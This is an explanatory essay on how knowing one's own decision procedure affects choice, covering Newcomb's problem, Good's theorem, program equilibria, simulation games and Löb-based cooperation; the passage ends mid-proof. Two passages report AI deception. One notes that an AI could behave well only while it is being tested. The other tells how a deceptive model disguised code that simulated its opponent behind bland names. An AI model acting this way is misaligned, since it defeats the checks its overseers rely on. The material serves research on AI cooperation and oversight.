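# When knowing its own decision procedure helps or harms an agent

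## Knowing one's own decision procedure and being known by others

An agent's decision procedure is the rule, program or disposition that turns its information into an action. For a chess engine it is a piece of code. For a person it is an unwritten mixture of habit, temperament and deliberation. Decision theory studies how a single agent should choose, and game theory studies agents whose results depend on one another's choices. Both usually assume that an agent has beliefs and preferences and picks the best available option, without having to reason about how it picks. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare such an agent to someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game and can work out what every button does without having to think about the player. Real agents are part of the world they act on, and so are their decision procedures, which both they and others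 can learn about.

Under certain conditions, information can only help an agent, because the agent can ignore whatever turns out to be useless. The statistician I. J. Good published a theorem to this effect in 1967. Information about decision procedures is unusually likely to violate the theorem's conditions. Seeing how takes some care, because discussions of "self-knowledge" and "transparency" tend to conflate relations that can hold separately.

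### Five relations to a decision procedure

Self-knowledge is an agent's information about its own decision procedure. It need not include what the procedure will output, just as a person can know the rules of long multiplication without knowing the product of 4,817 and 963. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives an example in which two agents run identical source code. Each can see that the code is identical and that they will therefore make the same choice, but neither can learn which choice except by deciding.

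Self-prediction is a belief about which action one will take, and it doesn't require understanding the procedure that selects the action. Someone who has ordered the fish every Friday for ten years can confidently predict this Friday's order even if they can't say why they order it.

Transparency is the degree to which other agents can learn an agent's decision procedure, and opacity is its absence. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives two cases with very different degrees of transparency. If the agent is a deterministic computer program and the other party has its source code, the other party can predict it perfectly. People playing rock-paper-scissors are less transparent, but most of them fall into patterns. One online bot that predicts its opponents' moves from past play had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and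 won 61% more often than it lost. It did this without anyone's source code, using only a modest edge in prediction. Software is much easier to expose than people are. MacDermott and colleagues point out that humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves, whereas anyone with access to an AI system's code or model weights can duplicate or inspect them.

Being similar to another agent is different from being known by it, since two agents can be alike although neither has learned anything about the other. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) considers a replica of the chooser that faces a replica of the chooser's problem. The replica's choice is a good guide to the chooser's own, and according to Lewis, it makes no difference to the decision whether anybody actually uses it as a guide. Another person who thinks in roughly the same way also counts as a replica, though a less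 exact one. Conversely, the rock-paper-scissors bot predicts people well although it is nothing like them.

A commitment is a restriction on one's later choices that one cannot undo. Giving a friend the car keys before a party, with instructions not to return them, comes close to this, whereas even a firm, sincere intention to take a taxi can be abandoned. People easily confuse commitment with transparency because a commitment usually has to be visible before it changes what anyone else does. But an agent can be perfectly transparent and have no commitments, in which case others can see that it will change its mind when the moment comes.

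What an agent knows about its procedure and what others know about it can vary independently:

| | Other agents know the procedure | Other agents do not know it |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent knows it** | A trading program that can read its own source code, which its owner has also posted online | A poker player who has worked out exactly how often to bluff and has told nobody |
| **The agent does not know it** | A rock-paper-scissors player, unaware of any habit, whose pattern a bot has picked up | A dog tracking a hare, when neither animal has any idea of the rule the dog follows |

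In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow use an old story about the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus' dog to show how little self-knowledge rational action requires. The dog comes to a place where three paths meet, smells that its quarry didn't take two of them, and sets off down the third. It acts sensibly on its belief about where the quarry is without knowing that it has this belief. The essay *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes a similar artificial agent. One module holds the agent's picture of the world and has no information about what the agent wants. A second module combines that picture with the agent's goals to compute the value of each action, and the first module has no access to this computation.

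The poker player who studies recordings of her own games learns something about her procedure and will probably gain by it, but she loses if her opponents study the same recordings. Poker is a game of pure conflict, though, and in other games a player can benefit when others know her procedure.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A game, in the technical sense, consists of some players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. A Nash equilibrium is a combination from which no player would gain by changing his or her own action while the others keep theirs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. With the row player's payoff first, the payoffs are:

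| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating means giving up 1 so that the other player receives 3. A player who defects gets 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other defects. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so it dominates cooperating. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives each player 0, although mutual cooperation would give each of them 2.

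Self-knowledge alone does not get the players out of this dilemma, since two agents who know for certain that they will defect still receive 0. A plain commitment to cooperate does not help either, because the other player can then get 3 by defecting. A procedure that cooperates only with those who cooperate back would help, provided the other player could verify it. If the players submit programs that read each other before acting, mutual cooperation can become an equilibrium among programs, called a program equilibrium, even though it is not an equilibrium among single actions. Similarity between the players might also help, if each is justified in reasoning that the other will probably do the same. A puzzle with only one chooser raises the same question of whether such reasoning is justified.

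### Newcomb's problem and three ways of choosing

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to the literature in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A being whose predictions of people's choices have almost always, perhaps always, come true has already predicted what the agent will do. It put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all of this.

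| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| **Take only the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever the predictor has predicted, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. Yet nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000, and nearly everyone who takes one leaves with a million. For Gardner's *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Nozick read the first 148 letters from readers about the puzzle and counted 89 for one box and 37 for both. The rest wanted to cheat or thought the set-up impossible. Some correspondents planned to settle on one box before the prediction was made, and hoped to switch to both at the last minute. Nozick remarked that they underestimated the predictor. A good predictor would foresee the switch despite their earlier intention to take one box. A commitment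 made before the prediction would have been different, because it would have kept them from switching.

The two main theories of rational choice part ways here. Let *K* stand for a complete description of everything that matters to the result and that the agent's act cannot influence. In Newcomb's problem there are two such descriptions, "the box is full" and "the box is empty". Let *u*(*A*, *K*) be the value of doing *A* when *K* holds. Evidential decision theory (EDT) has the agent choose the action that it would be the best news to learn it had taken, which means the action with the highest

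V(*A*) = Σ P(*K* | *A*) · *u*(*A*, *K*),

where the sum runs over the possible *K*, and P(*K* | *A*) is the probability of *K* given that the agent does *A*. Causal decision theory (CDT) has it choose the action with the best expected effects, the one with the highest

U(*A*) = Σ P(*K*) · *u*(*A*, *K*).

The only change is that the probability of *K* no longer depends on *A*. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, derives both formulas and gives the causal theorist's reason for the change, which is that the act has no influence on *K*, so any link between them is only evidence and a chooser should ignore it. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, taking one box is auspicious (a sign of a good outcome) but not efficacious (a cause of one).

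Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p*, whichever choice the agent makes, and that value is proportional to money. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 1,000,000*p*, and taking both is worth 1,000*p* + 1,001,000(1 − *p*), or 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*. Taking one box is therefore better when *p* exceeds 0.5005, which requires a predictor only slightly better than chance. At 99% accuracy, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. Under CDT, the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the choice. If the agent's probability that the box is full is *q*, taking one box is worth 1,000,000*q* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so the agent takes both.

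Lewis showed that the Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure. If "I get my million if the predictor expects me to leave the thousand" is replaced with "I get my million if the other player leaves his thousand", each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem in which the other prisoner takes the predictor's place. Lewis also gave a general threshold: if *r* is the ratio of the small prize to the large one, evidential reasoning favours giving up the small prize once the reliability exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. For Newcomb's sums, *r* is 0.001 and the threshold is again 0.5005. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player gives up 1 and could receive 3, so *r* is one third, and an agent following EDT cooperates once it thinks the chance that the other will choose as it does is greater than two thirds. This threshold is much higher, and a stranger may well not meet it.

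In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a third theory, under which an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, and should imagine that output changing wherever the procedure runs or someone accurately predicts it. They compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if we imagine that a sum had a different answer, we imagine both calculators showing it. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) treats the predictor's model of it as a second calculator, so it takes one box. It also cooperates with an exact twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as it would under EDT, and the twins earn 2 each, while twins following CDT earn 0.

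FDT and EDT agree in these cases for different reasons, and they disagree when a choice is merely correlated with a bad outcome. Suppose some bodily condition causes both a liking for cigarettes and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent following the standard form of EDT abstains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the condition. An agent following FDT smokes, because nothing in the condition computes or predicts its choice. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a problem with FDT. A fixed procedure has only one possible output on a given input, so the agent must reason about what would follow if a mathematical fact were different, and there is no satisfactory general account of how to do that.

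### When free information is worth having

Good's theorem holds that an agent who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by getting free information before it chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, notes that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and that a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson was another forerunner. Ahmed and Salow illustrate the theorem with a bet on a horse, Red Rum, in which the agent wins or loses a dollar. Suppose a tipster forecasts a win half the time. The horse wins with probability 0.7 when he forecasts a win and 0.1 when he forecasts a loss, so its overall chance is 0.4. Without the tip, betting has an expected value of 0.4 − 0.6 = −$0.20, so the agent does best not to bet and gets nothing. With the tip, the agent bets only when the tipster forecasts a win. The bet then has an expected value of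 0.7 − 0.3 = $0.40, and since this happens half the time, the tip is worth $0.20. If no forecast could raise the horse's chance above one half, the tip would be worth nothing but would do no harm.

The general proof takes one line. Write *e* for a possible result of looking and EU(*a* | *e*) for the expected utility of act *a* given that result. Then

Σ P(*e*) · max EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ max Σ P(*e*) · EU(*a* | *e*),

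where each maximum is over the available acts. On the left the agent picks the best act separately for each result. On the right it must pick one act for all of them. Anything it could do uninformed it can also do informed, by disregarding what it sees.

The argument depends on that last step, which assumes, as Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge*, that looking does not alter the thing looked at. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and when the time comes to use it he is sure it is dry because he lit it earlier to check. The assumption can also fail because other agents react to the fact that somebody has looked, and they may even react in advance. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an agent chooses between a black box and a white box, and can first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor put $1 in the black box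 if she expected the agent to look, and $2 in the white box if she expected it not to. The agent initially considers the two predictions equally likely, so if it does not look, it takes the white box. If it looks, it becomes confident that she foresaw this and takes the black one. With a predictor who is always right, agents that look get $1 and those that do not get $2. The weather is irrelevant, and the agent gets less money because it is the sort of agent that looks. The same can happen in ordinary games when an opponent knows that a player has become informed.

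The theorem also requires that the information not concern the act under consideration. Good's framework treats the state of the world as separate from the agent's choice. Skyrms shows what happens to EDT without that separation by offering the agent in Newcomb's problem a free peek into the opaque box, with the predictor just as accurate about people who receive the offer. An EDT agent that looks will take both boxes whether it sees a million dollars or nothing, because the contents are no longer in doubt. At 99% accuracy, its expected payoff is $11,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it doesn't, so it declines the peek. A CDT agent would take both boxes anyway, so it loses nothing by looking. An updateless agent, which follows the policy it would have chosen before receiving its information, has no need to avoid the peek either, because it would leave the $1,000 behind even if it saw the million.

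Complete self-prediction causes a more basic problem. The evidential formula uses the probability of each state given each act. Demski and Garrabrant observe that this probability is zero divided by zero for any act the agent is certain it will not perform. An agent that already knows what it will do therefore cannot use the formula to compare its options.

Finally, the agent must be sure that its later self will use the information well. Skyrms mentions a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from every observation and then picks the worst act available. If such an agent knows this about itself, it should avoid evidence. In the case of the peek, by contrast, the later self makes no mistake by its own standards. It applies the same theory as the earlier self but reaches a choice that the earlier self would have paid to prevent. If the agent could commit itself beforehand, and predictably,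 to taking one box regardless of what it saw, looking would do it no harm.

Too little self-knowledge can also defeat the theorem. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with one hand, sixty possible positions and no markings, which an observer can read only to within one position. Two bets are on sale at 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the hand is at an even position, the other if it is at an odd one. Before looking, the observer values each bet at 50 cents and declines both. Suppose the hand is at 53. A glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of the three are even, so the bet on even now seems to be worth about 67 cents. She buys it and loses. The same happens wherever the hand points, so looking always costs her 60 cents. If she could tell that her glance had left open exactly 52 to 54, she could work out that the hand was at 53, but her view is too blurred for her to tell exactly which positions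 it rules out. Philosophers dispute whether perception ever works like this. Good's proof excludes such cases by assuming that the agent always knows which of several mutually exclusive things it has learned.

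## Programs that recognise or simulate one another

In a program game, each player of an ordinary game submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the others' source code and outputs an action, and the players get the payoffs that the ordinary game assigns to those actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Players cannot change their programs once the programs have started reading one another, so the set-up combines full transparency with commitment.

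*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) credits the idea of program equilibrium to McAfee (1984), Howard (1988), Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz (2004), who named it. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) asked Oesterheld where games between programs that can read each other's code might arise, and Oesterheld gave the example of a charity that publishes the source code of the AI system that allocates its donations. Trading firms also let programs make decisions, but trading is close to a zero-sum game and the firms have good reason to keep their code secret.

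### Cooperating only with copies

All four of the early authors found the same program for the Prisoner's Dilemma:

    if the opponent's text is identical to this program's text: cooperate
    otherwise: defect

If both players submit this program, each copy finds a match and cooperates, so each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and can get at most 0, so neither player gains by changing programs. The program is unexploitable because it cooperates only with a copy of itself, which also cooperates. Transparency therefore adds mutual cooperation as an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too, because nobody can get more than 0 against a program that always defects.

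The players need no evidential reasoning to choose the copy-recognising program. A player following CDT who expects the other to submit it should submit it too, because each player's choice of text affects what the other's program does. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, observes that a program outputs its decision only after the opponent has had access to its code, so the benefit of cooperating comes from something that has already happened. A program that weighed the effects of its output at that moment, as CDT recommends, would therefore defect. The copy-recognising program instead follows a rule that its author had reason to choose.

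Copy recognition can support much more than mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, a result that describes every payoff the players could get in equilibrium. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates it as follows: a set of payoffs is achievable in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of strategies, which may involve independent randomising, produces them. They are individually rational if each player gets at least their minimax payoff, the lowest level to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. To achieve these payoffs, each program plays its assigned part if the others' texts are the expected ones, and otherwise punishes.

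In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minimax payoff is 0, so any feasible outcome that gives both players at least 0 can be an equilibrium. Suppose one program always cooperates with its expected partner, and the partner cooperates 60% of the time. The first player gets 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, and the second gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. The first player accepts this because submitting any other program would bring 0. The second could cooperate as rarely as one time in three, which would reduce the first player's payoff to 0. The theorem therefore allows a great many equilibria and does not identify which one the players should aim for.

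They would also have to agree on the exact text. Critch points out that adding a comment to one of two copies, which doesn't change how the program runs, makes them defect against each other because their texts no longer match. The players then get 0 instead of 2. An extra space has the same effect, and so does writing one program in C++ and the other in Python. Players who can talk beforehand may agree on a text, but people who write their programs separately, perhaps years apart, almost certainly won't produce the same one by luck.

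A looser test would tolerate such differences, but it is easy to cheat. Oesterheld told Filan about a tournament around 2014 in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. As he recalls, the winning program contained the right words and defected anyway. Requiring a full match is harder to abuse, because a program that matches in every character contains the same test and will apply it in the same way.

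### How a program can know its own text

The reliability of the full match depends on self-knowledge, since the program has to compare the opponent with itself. But the program needs very little self-knowledge, because it can compare two strings of characters without understanding what either does or predicting its own action.

Nor does the program need special access to its own code. A program can be written so that it reproduces its own text, and programmers call such programs quines. An English sentence can do the same:

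Write down the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write down the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction ends up with the whole line, including the instruction. A copy-recognising program can use the same method. It stores a string that contains its own text, except for a gap where the string itself belongs. When it runs, it fills the gap with a quoted copy of the string to get its complete text, then compares that with the opponent's. Kleene's recursion theorem, from the 1930s, shows that this always works. For any program that takes a text as an extra input, there is a second program that behaves exactly as the first would if given the second program's text. According to Oesterheld, the results about the Prisoner's Dilemma are the same whether programs receive their own code as an input or have to reconstruct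 it.

### Simulation that comes to an end

A program could also ignore the opponent's text and respond to its behaviour. The obvious way is to run the opponent's program and copy its move. This works if only one player does it. If Alice submits such a program first and Bob can read it before writing his own, Bob should submit a program that cooperates, because Alice's program will copy his move. If both submit it, Alice's program runs Bob's, which runs Alice's, and so on, so no run ever finishes.

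Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a small dose of unconditional cooperation:

    with probability ε: cooperate
    otherwise: run the opponent's program against this program, and copy its action

When two of these grounded programs meet, each run has a chance ε of ending the chain of simulations by cooperating outright. Some run eventually does so with probability 1. Each earlier run then copies the cooperation of the run it called, so both programs cooperate however long the chain was.

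Against a program that always defects, the grounded program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies the defection. The defector gets 3 with probability ε and 0 the rest of the time, an average of 3ε. Cooperating would have brought 2, so defection doesn't pay as long as ε is below 2/3. Partial defection is no better. If the opponent cooperates with probability *p*, the grounded program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*, and the opponent's average payoff is

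3[ε + (1 − ε)*p*] − *p* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*p*,

which rises with *p* whenever ε is below 2/3. The best reply is to cooperate always.

A smaller ε makes defection less rewarding but lengthens the chain of simulations. Each player's decision takes an average of 1/ε program runs, counting the first. At ε = 0.05, a defector gets 0.15 and each decision takes 20 runs. At ε = 0.01, a defector gets 0.03 and each decision takes 100 runs. Filan objected that this is wasteful, since nearly all the runs just simulate the other program. Oesterheld agreed, and suggested that a good compiler could detect the pattern and skip to the answer.

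The grounded program is slightly exploitable, because with probability ε it cooperates with a defector and its owner gets −1. But it can cooperate with programs whose text is very different from its own. Comments, spacing and programming language don't matter, and two grounded programs with different values of ε still cooperate. Oesterheld showed that it also cooperates with programs that search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate. It doesn't reach mutual cooperation with the copy-recognising program, which finds a mismatch and defects. Unlike that program, which compares its own text with its opponent's, the grounded program needs its text only as input for the opponent's program.

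In the abstract of *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the opponent's previous move. The program's outright cooperation corresponds to that first round, and the simulated action corresponds to the opponent's previous move. Other strategies for repeated games can be turned into programs for a single game in the same way if they respond only to the opponent's last move.

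Like tit for tat, the grounded program cooperates with an opponent that cooperates unconditionally, so its owner gets 2 instead of the 3 that defecting would have brought. Filan found this "pretty sad". Oesterheld was less sure, seeing no reason to be nice to an opponent that mindlessly cooperates, but a possible reason if the opponent is strategic. A strategic opponent might choose at random between a program that always cooperates and a second program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with the first. Somebody who meets the first program can't rule out being in a simulation run by the second, in which case defecting to gain the extra 1 would be a mistake.

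### Three or more players

Cooper and colleagues show that the natural extension to three players, simulating both of the others with probability 1 − ε and acting outright with probability ε, fails because the simulations can multiply faster than they end. At ε = 0.05, each run starts 1.9 new runs on average. A run that simulates two others finishes only if both of them do, so the probability *f* that a run eventually finishes satisfies *f* = ε + (1 − ε)*f*². For ε below one half, the relevant solution is *f* = ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.05 this is about 5%, so the program never outputs anything the other 95% of the time.

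Simulating one randomly chosen player avoids the explosion. This is enough for a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where anyone who sees a defection can punish everybody by defecting. In other games, the punisher has to know who defected first. If Alice simulates Bob and sees him defect, he may have done so only because he simulated Carol and saw her defect.

In Cooper and colleagues' solution, each program fixes the depth of its simulations at the start. In one version, all the programs can read a shared sequence of random numbers. A program counts the entries before the first one smaller than ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. If the count is three, it runs every player's program, including its own, on shortened versions of the sequence to find out what each would do with counts of zero, one and two. It then responds to these results as if they were the history of a repeated game.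 Every simulated program has a smaller count than the program that runs it, so the process must end. If the programs also store results instead of recomputing them, the average running time is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

With shared randomness, programs that simulate one another can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than their minimax payoff. Without it, they can't sustain all of these payoffs, as Cooper and colleagues prove with a game about three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. At most two pirates can run off with the gold. Each one who does gets 14, and the rest get nothing. Any two pirates can prevent this by hiring lawyers, and then everyone gets 9. Programs that recognise exact texts could keep all three cooperating, because if one pirate submitted an unexpected program, the other two would hire lawyers.

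Programs that only simulate have more trouble, because their random choices are independent. Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, and all the simulations within one program's run show the same result. Each of the other two then detects the defection with a probability of at most 3/4, independently of whether it really happens and of what the other one detects. Both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate averages 10.75. If they punish by defecting instead, the first pirate averages about 10.66, which is still more than 10. Cooper and colleagues extend the argument to every program that examines its opponents only by running them and doesn't punish by refusing to halt. The limitation disappears in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, because then it doesn't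 matter whether punishments coincide. In other games, players who simulate behaviour instead of comparing texts gain robustness but lose some cooperative outcomes, unless they can share a source of randomness.

### Paying to simulate

In a program game, all players can read each other's programs for free. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other, and must pay to do so. In one example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage it. If the system cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If Bobble has instructed it to defect, Bobble takes the full $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Without simulation, Alice expects the system to defect, so she declines and neither she nor Bobble gains anything.

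Now suppose that Bobble shares some of the code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the system in isolation and find out what it will do. Bobble would always cooperate if she always paid, making the simulation a waste of money, and would always defect if she never paid. In the equilibrium where they do business, Bobble defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. Blind trust is worth 0.93 × 25,000 − 0.07 × 100,000 = $16,250 to her, and simulating is worth the same, 0.93 × 25,000 − 7,000. Bobble gets $25,000 from cooperating and averages the same from defecting, since it collects $150,000 the one time in six that Alice trusts blindly. Both do much better than when Alice walked away, although walking away remains an equilibrium.

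Alice doesn't check more often as checking gets cheaper, because her 5/6 depends only on Bobble's payoffs. It is the probability that keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Instead, Bobble defects less often as the price falls, and at $1,000 he defects only 1% of the time. If the price goes above $20,000, Alice is better off walking away. Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap enough simulation allows both players to gain in a broad class of games where the only obstacle to cooperation is that the simulator can't trust the other player.

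In other games simulation does harm. In zero-sum games it can only hurt the player being simulated, as poker players would expect. More surprisingly, it can hurt the player who does the simulating, even when it is free and optional. In the following game, the row player can simulate the column player:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player chooses Left, which is better whatever the row player does. The row player replies with Down and gets 2. A column player who expects to be simulated knows that Left will bring Down and a payoff of 1, while Right will bring Up and a payoff of 2. The column player therefore chooses Right, and the row player gets only 1. The row player's ability to simulate has allowed the column player to commit to Right. When simulating is free, the original outcome is still an equilibrium,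 but it disappears if the row player is paid even a small amount to simulate.

Simulation can also hurt both players. Two people could found a company together and earn 100 each, with the second keeping the money in an account protected by a four-letter password. If the first can simulate the second, the first can learn the password and take everything. The second foresees this and refuses to start the company, so neither gets anything. Their cooperation depended on the second keeping the choice of password secret, and full transparency would expose it.

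### Not knowing whether one is being simulated

Kovařík and colleagues assume that Bobble's system either can't tell whether it is in Alice's test or can't act on the difference. If it could do both, Bobble would instruct it to cooperate in the test and defect afterwards, and Alice would learn nothing from the test. They list this as a limitation that may become more serious as AI systems grow more capable. Another limitation they list is that Bobble might give Alice false code, or change the code after she has tested it, which would remove the commitment assumed in program games.

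Uncertainty of this kind can also support cooperation when both players are simulated. Cooper and colleagues compare their shared-randomness programs to a joint simulation device that Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed in 2024. Before acting, the players watch a simulation of themselves playing the game. The simulated players have also watched such a simulation with probability 1 − ε, and the same holds at each level below. This device also supports a full folk theorem.

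In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation can depend on the players not knowing whether they are in the real game or a simulation. Suppose both follow the rule "cooperate unless somebody defected in what I have just watched", and a player who has seen only cooperation considers defecting. With probability ε the game is real, and defecting brings 3 instead of 2. With probability 1 − ε it is a simulation that others will watch, so the real players will defect and get 0 each instead of 2. If the player cares only about the real payoff, defecting is worthwhile only if ε is greater than 2(1 − ε), which means above 2/3, the same threshold as for the grounded program. At ε = 0.05, the expected gain is 0.05 and the expected loss is 1.90.

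A player who could tell that it was in the real game would defect and gain 1. If both players could tell, they would cooperate in every simulation, defect in reality, and end up with 0 each. They are therefore better off not knowing which run of their decision procedure they are in, even if they know the procedure itself perfectly.

### Language models as authors and readers

Until recently, people wrote all the programs in such games, mostly to prove theorems about them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write and read the programs. They first tested reading alone, with 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model had to predict from the code whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6% of the time. It still scored 84.2% after the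 researchers removed the comments and replaced the names with meaningless strings, so it was not just relying on descriptive labels. The models were less accurate on programs that made random choices.

The researchers then had copies of the model Kimi K2 play against each other over ten stages. In each stage, both copies wrote a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds. Before writing, a copy could study its opponent's previous program and all the earlier results. The programs received both players' current code when they ran, so neither had to be a quine. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their score, others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and others to deceive where it helped. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players on a grid earn a point for any coin they pick up, but the other player loses two points if the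 coin is that player's colour.

All three types generally did best when paired with a cooperative model. The deceptive models did not substantially outscore their opponents, and the cooperative models lost only moderate amounts to the other two types. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated what would happen in a large population where successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative models was stable, and so was a population of deceptive models.

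Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not run the same games with the code hidden, so their results don't show that transparency made the models more cooperative. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat, which responds to past moves and works just as well when the opponent's code is secret. The models did keep reacting to each other between stages, and a judge model classed only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to what the opponent had done before.

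A smaller experiment tested something closer to the copy-recognising program. The researchers asked pairs of DeepSeek-V3 models to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. The programs did not have to match exactly, and the models could not coordinate. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. The models could therefore write programs that cooperate even when their text differs. But the instructions asked for such programs and suggested tit for tat as a fallback, so the experiment doesn't show that models would choose to write them. It also doesn't show that the programs would resist an opponent that faked similarity.

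One deceptive model in the Coin Game planned that sort of disguise. It had noticed that its opponent always moved by a simple greedy rule, and decided to simulate the opponent's next move before choosing its own. To hide this, it planned to add a harmless-looking decoy function, give the simulation bland names, and describe the whole thing as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The program it submitted had the simulation and the bland names but no decoy. Its opponent could read all of the code, but would have had to work out what it did.

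## Cooperation by proving things about oneself

A program that can read its opponent's code doesn't have to compare texts or run simulations. It can also try to prove a theorem about what the opponent will do. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program of this kind called FairBot, which Vladimir Slepnev first analysed in an unpublished draft:

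    search for a proof that the opponent cooperates with this program
    if there is one: cooperate
    otherwise: defect

The proofs are formal proofs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs are texts, which can be encoded as numbers, so statements about them can be written as statements about numbers. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so FairBot can go through all possible texts and test whether each one is the proof it needs.

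FairBot finds a proof and cooperates if the other program always cooperates, and it finds no proof and defects if the other program always defects. The case of FairBot against FairBot is harder, because the first program needs a proof that the second will find a proof that the first will find a proof, and so on. Nothing in the code stops this regress, as the small chance of outright cooperation does in the grounded program. Both searches therefore seem bound to fail, which would make both programs defect.

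Both programs cooperate. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, every one of them at first either gave the wrong answer or reached the right one by an invalid argument. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report a similar result from talks to about 100 graduate students and faculty, around 95% of whom expected defection after five minutes of discussion in small groups.

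### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □X for "X has a proof in the system", and read the arrow as "if … then". Löb's theorem states:

If the system proves □X → X, then the system proves X.

In words, if the system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then it can prove the statement. Critch and colleagues recall the logician Raymond Smullyan's story about a cure that works if and only if the patient believes in it. A patient who knows this and reasons like the system in the theorem will come to believe in the cure, and it will work.

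To apply the theorem, take two FairBots, which may be in different programming languages. Let A stand for "the first cooperates with the second" and B for "the second cooperates with the first". Peano arithmetic proves each of these lines:

1. □B → A. This is the first program's rule, and it follows from its code.
2. □A → B. This is the second program's rule.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of both statements contains a proof of each.
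4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This combines the three lines above.
5. A and B. This is Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as X.

Since "A and B" has a proof, both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

All of the surprise is in line 5, so it helps to see why Löb's theorem is true in this case. The proof avoids the regress by using a sentence that refers to itself, much as a quine contains its own text. Let C stand for "both programs cooperate", and let Ψ be the sentence "If this sentence has a proof, then C". Now reason as follows:

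1. Suppose Ψ has a proof.
2. Then the system can also prove that Ψ has a proof, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that the system can reproduce.
3. Ψ states that if Ψ has a proof, then C. Joining the proof of Ψ to the proof that Ψ has a proof gives a proof of C.
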